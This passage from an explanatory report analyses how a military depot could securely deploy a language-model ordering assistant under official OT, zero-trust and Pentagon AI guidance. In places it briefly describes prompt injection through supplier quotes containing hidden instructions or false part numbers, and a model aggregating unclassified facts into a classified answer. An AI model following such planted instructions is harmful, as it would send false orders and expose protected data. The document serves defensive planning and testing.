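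People have long been able to combine facts in this way without a language model. GAO's *Information Environment* (2025) examines the traces that military personnel and operations leave online. In one of its examples, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon must do better to safeguard public information, GAO warns*, someone could combine press releases, news, social media posts and ship coordinates to project a vessel's route and disrupt an aircraft carrier's operations. With a model, a user may combine facts like these by accident when asking for a summary.

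Document permissions don't stop a model from combining unclassified documents into a classified answer, because the software checks each document separately and every one may pass. Officials also can't classify all the combinations in advance, since a collection of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. If a classified answer appears on an unclassified system, security staff call it a data spill. Spills already made up nearly 60% of the contractor security violations in another GAO review, Executive Gov reported, though it did not link them to AI.

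The depot could base access on what a user has already read, so that someone who has opened a ship's sailing date can't also open the fuel orders of the unit it carries. The rule would have to apply across conversations, or users could get around it by starting a new chat. It would also block some planners who need both facts. Keeping the data apart is simpler. The proposed ordering assistant can't read transport planning data, so it can't combine a sailing date with a fuel order. That protection would be lost if the managers later connected the assistant to transport planning so that clerks could ask when a pump will arrive.

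## Official guidance on building security in from the start

Government agencies have published a lot of advice on what an organization should decide before connecting a language model to its systems. The agencies see incidents and intelligence that outsiders don't, but they seldom test the measures they recommend, and much of the advice is not binding. Readers should treat it as expert judgment and check who wrote each document and whom it covers.

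The December 2025 joint guidance on AI in OT is the closest match to the depot's problem and is also the source of the list of AI uses at each Purdue level. CISA and Australia's cyber security center wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. BP, Cisco, four security companies and some Australian infrastructure operators contributed. Several of these companies sell the kinds of firewalls and monitoring tools that the guidance recommends. All the actions in it are voluntary, according to its disclaimer.

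The agencies refer operators to other guidance and standards and report no tests of their own. In their one detailed example, which is fictional, an operator wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before choosing a product, the operator writes down what the system must achieve (25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, among other goals) and what it must not do, such as use more than 80% of the network's bandwidth. The example is not evidence that AI can meet such targets, but the method is useful because an operator that has written down its limits in advance can reject a product that breaks them.

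### What the joint principles recommend

The agencies want operators to consider first whether they need AI or whether an established tool would do. NSA (2025) summarized the advice as using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. Part of the depot's work would fail this test, because ordinary software can compare prices that suppliers enter in fixed fields. The depot has a case for using a language model only on the quotes and notes that arrive as prose.

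For operators who go ahead, the document adopts four stages from earlier British and American guidelines: design, procurement or development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Operators should consider security from the start of the design, choose suppliers that follow secure practices, deploy the system behind proper segmentation and access controls, and keep it updated. An operator has to add a stage for retirement, which the list omits and which matters because an assistant holds credentials and copies of the site's data.

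The advice most specific to OT concerns the direction of connections and is meant to keep the AI system from becoming "a persistent attack path into OT". The agencies prefer push-based or brokered transfer. In a push-based design, warehouse automation might send the assistant an hourly count of crane faults and accept nothing back. In a brokered design, a server between the two collects data from one and holds it for the other, so they never connect directly. If data must continue to the business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfer through a holding area that staff can audit. They also recommend sending only the features or summaries the AI needs, so that an intruder can learn less about the equipment.

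This would protect the depot's cranes from the assistant's commands, but the stock system could still send them retrieval orders based on a false order. The managers therefore need a check on that older path, such as requiring a supervisor's approval when a single order would move more than a set amount of stock.

Any new connection should go through the site's existing DMZ or jump host (a guarded machine that administrators must log in to before they can reach others). A supplier may offer its own remote maintenance link, which is quicker to install but bypasses the boundary that security staff monitor. Managers should inspect the existing boundary before relying on it, since CISA and the Coast Guard found that one organization's designated gateways lacked the necessary protection.

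For equipment control, the agencies distinguish passive systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which influence the process directly. Staff can feed a passive system's recommendations into their normal procedure for approving changes. An active system needs more caution because a problem can escalate before an operator notices. The agencies advise limiting active control without a person in the loop, but they don't forbid it. Where AI updates control logic, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from a second sensor or points at which a person must step in. The phishing experiments give some reason to rely on thresholds rather than on a person's attention.

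The guidance is firmer about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology (OT). The reason it gives is that a model can invent a plausible falsehood and an operator may act on it. Models have improved a great deal in the year since, which weakens that argument. The document also lists obstacles that better answers would not remove, including slow responses, decisions that auditors can't trace and a lack of safety certification. Prompt injection is another. The judgment covers decisions such as whether a crane may move while someone is beneath it, but not tasks such as drafting an order for a fuel pump.

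The agencies also want any process that uses AI to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual work, with a threshold set in advance for switching. Returning to manual work is possible only if people can still do the job. The agencies warn that staff may lose manual skills, and suggest training them to check the AI against other sensors and their own senses. At the depot, clerks could compare quotes by hand one day a month.

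Contracts should make suppliers disclose how their products use AI, where the model runs and which software components the product contains. The operator should control when AI features are on, and should ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. The agencies also add an unusual duty for suppliers to tell customers about any signs they find that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. An ordinary vulnerability notice would not cover this, because a model can give bad advice without any flaw in its software. A single depot may be too small a customer to win such terms, so a central purchasing body would have a better chance.

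### What binds a military depot

If the depot belongs to the US military, stricter rules apply to its cranes. The Department of War's *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, from November 2025, is "authoritative" guidance that the department expects owners to implement. Zero trust means checking every request, wherever in the network it comes from. A directive from July 2025 already required every part of the department to reach a minimum "target level" of zero trust, in OT as well as IT. The guidance covers the department's own logistics handling, transport networks and power grids, but not weapon systems or what the department calls defense critical infrastructure, which will get separate guidance. An owner may drop an activity that doesn't suit a system if the assessor records the reason.

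Humphrey (2026), in *Cyber Digital Twin-Informed Zero Trust*, counts 84 outcomes at the target level, due by fiscal 2030, and 21 at the advanced level, due by fiscal 2033. Resnick (2025), from the Pentagon's zero-trust office, labels both dates "notional" in his slides. IT systems are due to reach the target level in fiscal 2027. A depot could therefore connect an assistant years before the equipment behind it must have the full set of controls.

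CISA wrote *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) with the Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, for the same engineers and any other organization with OT. The agencies call it "neither reasonable nor feasible" to apply IT methods wholesale to OT. They describe segmentation as one of the most effective controls in OT, but warn that people bridge gaps between networks, misconfigure boundaries and write rules that are too permissive. They also advise against connecting the login systems of IT and OT. Keeping those systems separate would have closed one of Volt Typhoon's routes.

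Both documents build on two older references. NIST Special Publication 800-82 is a general guide to OT security. IEC 62443 is an international series of standards. Engineers using it group equipment with similar security needs into zones and treat the channels between zones as conduits, each with its own rules. They then set a target level of protection based on how skilled and well equipped they expect an attacker to be. The main benefit for the depot is that someone has to list and justify each of the assistant's links as a conduit. Neither reference is law, although the department uses both in its own guidance.

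The joint principles treat Purdue levels 4 and 5 as business networks, while the department's zero-trust guidance places them in the "operational layer" of an OT environment, separate from enterprise IT. A team that works from both should refer to each system by name rather than by level number.

In 2025, the Department of War announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct for its systems in general, to replace a process it considered too dependent on static checklists. The construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboarding and operations. Security starts in the design phase, and automated monitoring starts when the system is deployed. The build phase runs until a system reaches initial operating capability, and comprehensive testing comes before full operating capability, so some people may use a system before anyone has tested it thoroughly. The announcement lists principles,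 not specific controls, so the depot can't use it to determine what to test.

A more concrete rule, the Pentagon's instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", took effect on September 8, 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction treats AI-written code as unverified input. A person must approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety. Teams must record which models and versions they used, and may not put non-public code or documentation into outside AI services that the department hasn't approved. The department's components must also determine the risks of each AI capability, check its performance before deployment and keep monitoring it afterward.

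Section 1512 of the fiscal 2026 defense law requires a security and governance policy for all AI used within the Defense Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, puts the deadline at 180 days after enactment on December 18, 2025, which fell in mid-June 2026. A report to Congress was due by August 31. It had to cover current practice, gaps and commercial tools that protect AI while it runs, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

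Section 1513 concerns the AI that the department buys. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) summarizes it as a security framework whose requirements must weigh costs against benefits. Law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the department must then write the framework into its contract rules and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its program for checking contractors' security. Contractors would have to comply only after that.

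The Pentagon has since suspended part of CMMC. Its second phase, due on November 10, 2026, would have required outside assessors to confirm compliance (SecurityInfoWatch, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*, 2026). The department halted it in July after complaints about the burden on small companies. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that contractors must still meet the requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information in NIST Special Publication 800-171. For now the department relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government checks. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that CMMC had never addressed the resilience of a manufacturing line. Even before the pause, therefore, the depot could have learned little about a supplier's factory equipment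 from a certificate.

If the managers let the assistant send orders by itself, they should also consult *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which CISA (2026) released on May 1 with the NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes it as the five countries' first guidance specifically on agents. According to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it is 30 pages long and concerns systems in which language models interpret information, make decisions and act on their own. It covers critical infrastructure, including the defense sector (NSA, 2026).

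| Rule or guidance | Issued by | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| AI in OT, 2025 | CISA and eight partners | Nobody |
| Zero trust for OT, 2026 | CISA and four partners | Nobody |
| AI agents, 2026 | CISA and five partners | Nobody |
| NIST 800-82 and IEC 62443 | Standards bodies | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator requires them |
| Zero trust for OT, 2025 | Department of War | Owners of the department's OT, with exemptions |
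| Risk Management Construct, 2025 | Department of War | The department's system owners |
| Accelerated Mission Software, 2026 | Department of War | The department's software teams |
| Section 1512 | Congress | The department |
| Section 1513 | Congress | The department now, and contractors once it changes their contract rules |
| NIST 800-171 | NIST, through defense contracts | Contractors that hold controlled unclassified information |

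Further official guidance may come from two proposals, neither of which is law. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October proposal for reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying models rapidly.

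Most of these rules don't apply to commercial ports and railroads that handle military cargo. The department's zero-trust requirements cover only its own equipment, and the guidance for everyone else is voluntary.

### The depot's assistant from first requirement to retirement

None of these documents describes a parts-ordering assistant, so the managers would have to adapt their guidance to one. The table shows one way to do this. The last column lists faults that are easy to prevent at that stage but hard to correct later.

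| Stage | Decision | Who is responsible | Evidence required | Costly fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Whether to use a language model, and what it may never do | Depot commander | Time and error rates of the present process, and a trial of simpler software | Nobody has stated that a clerk must approve every order |
| Design | Which zones it connects, and in which direction | Security engineer, with the warehouse engineer's agreement | A list of every conduit and what could go wrong in each | One account works in all zones |
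| Procurement | Which supplier, on what terms | Contracting officer | Component list, model version, hosting location, rules on data use | The supplier may train on the depot's data |
| Testing | Whether it is ready for live records | A tester from outside the project | Results with false part numbers, hidden instructions and a broken connection | The software doesn't record where each value came from |
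| Deployment | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Authorizing official, the senior person who accepts it | Working firewall rules, trained clerks, a rehearsed return to manual work | A supplier's temporary access stays open |
| Operation | Whether to accept each update and keep the system running | System owner | Repeated tests, reviewed logs, orders checked against the catalog | Staff can no longer do the work by hand |
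| Retirement | What to delete and what to keep | System owner and network administrator | Proof that every old key fails | A forgotten account still works |

The first row matters most because later stages build on it. If the requirement states that a clerk approves every order, engineers can enforce it in the ordering system by denying the assistant's account permission to send anything. If nobody writes the requirement down, engineers may leave approval as a setting in the assistant, which a busy manager can switch off. A year later, the depot may have reassigned the clerks, and restoring approval would mean hiring and training people as well as changing software.

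Contractors will need access to maintain the assistant. In its zero-trust advice, CISA recommends at least some way to limit and monitor what outside companies can do. The depot could give each technician an account that works only through the jump host, and only for a few hours after a named employee opens it. The contract should also require the company to report intrusions into any of its networks, which is a broader requirement than Transcom sets for its contractors.

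Suppliers seldom have a list of the software components in crane controllers, which may be decades old. Taking an inventory with a standard network scan may knock an old device offline, so CISA recommends listening to existing traffic instead. Engineers should take the inventory before the design is final. If they discover during deployment that a controller can't restrict who connects to it, they will have to add protection in front of it and perhaps move the boundary the design relied on.

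War is also likely to interrupt communications. CISA advises making each OT zone as self-sufficient as possible, so that critical functions don't rely on outside networks. If the connection failed, the depot would lose access to a rented cloud model. It could keep a smaller model on site, but the small open models in the Purdue study were by far the easiest to mislead. A local copy of the catalog and a practiced manual procedure would be safer. The warehouse needs emergency accounts for people who can't reach the normal login system. These accounts should expire quickly and leave a record of their use. When the connection returns, software should recheck any waiting drafts, because prices and stock will have changed.

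Updates create a conflict because IT staff install security fixes quickly, while OT engineers review each change for its effects on safety, operations and maintenance. CISA recommends a full backup before and after each change. The depot can apply a different rule to each part of the system. It should install a fix for the assistant's web server quickly, but a new version of the model can wait until it has passed the same false-quote tests as the old one, since newer models have not always resisted injection better. Waiting is possible only if the supplier keeps the old version available for a while, which the managers have to agree in the contract.

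The incident plan has to cover attacks on the assistant as well as ordinary failures. Suppose a clerk notices that a quote has changed a part number. Staff would disable the assistant's accounts, save its logs and switch to manual ordering. They would then find every order that drew on documents from that supplier, check each against the catalog and stop those that hadn't shipped. The cranes could keep working on confirmed orders. Staff can trace the affected orders only if the software recorded the source of each value when the order was placed, because engineers can't add that record later.

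Deleting the assistant at retirement would leave its access in place. An administrator must revoke each key in the system that accepts it, then try the key to confirm that it fails. The depot must also remove the firewall rules, gateway software, supplier accounts and searchable copy of notes and quotes, though it may need to keep the logs for later investigations. Deletion won't remove what a supplier's model has learned from the depot's records, so the managers have to rule out such training during procurement. The joint principles add that sensor readings, which normally have a short life, can persist in a model trained on them.

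### A proposal for older equipment

Humphrey's paper, published by the Naval Postgraduate School in April 2026, proposes a way to protect old controllers without replacing them. Humphrey manages research at the Defense Logistics Agency, which runs warehouses and fuel distribution for the armed forces. Under the plan, microsegmentation would restrict each device to the connections it needs. A digital twin, a virtual copy of the equipment and its network, would receive live data through a one-way link and let engineers simulate attacks safely. Machine-learning models trained on the twin would monitor the real network and automatically restrict any device that behaved strangely.

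The team is building the segmentation first because the other parts need boundaries they can adjust. Humphrey reports that the team has restricted individual devices in a test environment based on a typical agency facility without disrupting operations. But some old controllers run software that works poorly with the new enforcement tools, so the team needs workarounds. Other devices find each other by broadcasting to the whole network. Segmentation blocks these broadcasts, and each exception that allows them could also help an attacker.

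These are early results from someone whose program funds the work, and the paper gives no figures for how well the boundaries resist an attack. It cites the security company Fortinet, which reported that organizations with integrated platforms had up to 93% fewer incidents than those with flat networks. Fortinet sells such platforms, and organizations that buy them may differ in other ways.

The automatic response is the riskiest part. Humphrey acknowledges that a wrong rule could cut a controller off from its supervisor and disrupt the physical process, and that an attacker might corrupt the twin's baseline of normal behavior. In ConfGuard's simulations, an attacker did something very similar by gradually shifting sensor readings. The depot could adopt the segmentation now and have any later detection system alert an engineer instead of disconnecting a crane.

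### The case for speed

A seven-stage process looks slow next to Transcom's wartime practice of asking for a working version within 24 hours. The command had good reasons to move quickly. A cable about overflight restrictions may be useless two days later, and planners without a tool will keep sorting cables by hand or paste them into something less secure. Early versions also show what people need. Transcom put engineers beside operators, so it could correct a misunderstanding in an afternoon that might have lasted a year in a written requirement.

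Segmentation adds to the delay because each new data flow across a boundary needs approval. If 33 applications each required two data feeds, and one reviewer took half a day to review each feed, the reviews would take 33 working days and the ships would leave before they were finished. A commander might reasonably accept more risk of intrusion to avoid that delay.

A shared platform allows much of this work to happen before the emergency. If the 33 applications drew on the same ten feeds, reviewing each feed once would take five days. The platform's owners can also provide logins, permissions, activity logs, approved models, tested hosting and a way to shut down one application without stopping the others. The Pentagon's risk management construct uses the term "inheritance" for a system using controls that the organization already provides, and "reciprocity" for officials reusing an earlier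 assessment. Samuelson, Transcom's AI chief, gave Vincent a similar reason for choosing the Maven Smart System, calling the ability to share within it "really, really powerful".

When applications share a platform's controls, one mistake in the platform's permissions could expose all of them. An assessment made for one use may also not fit another. For example, a feed of sailing dates might be safe in a planning dashboard but unsafe in an assistant that also reads fuel orders. The team that builds each application has to test for errors that no platform can check for in advance, such as a summary that leaves out an important cable or an incorrect supplier part number.

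The instruction on AI-assisted software, which took effect about six months after Transcom's first prototypes, would now slow such a team a little because a person must review AI-written code and approve any AI-generated change that affects security. The team would have fewer such changes to make if it used a platform that handles logins and permissions itself.

Platform managers could set limits based on what each prototype can do. An application that only reads approved data and shows a summary to a person could go live within a day. One that writes to records or contacts outsiders would wait for the tests in the depot's table. This rule need not have delayed the two tools that Samuelson described in detail, which summarized cables and movements. Every prototype could also expire after 30 days unless someone agreed to own it and complete the missing work. That would have forced a decision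 about each Transcom prototype that stayed in use into the autumn.

The depot could start the same way. On the first day, the assistant could show a clerk the suppliers' offers side by side without having an account on the ordering system. This would save the clerk some time immediately, and the managers could use the following weeks to build the catalog check and test it with false quotes before letting the assistant save a draft.
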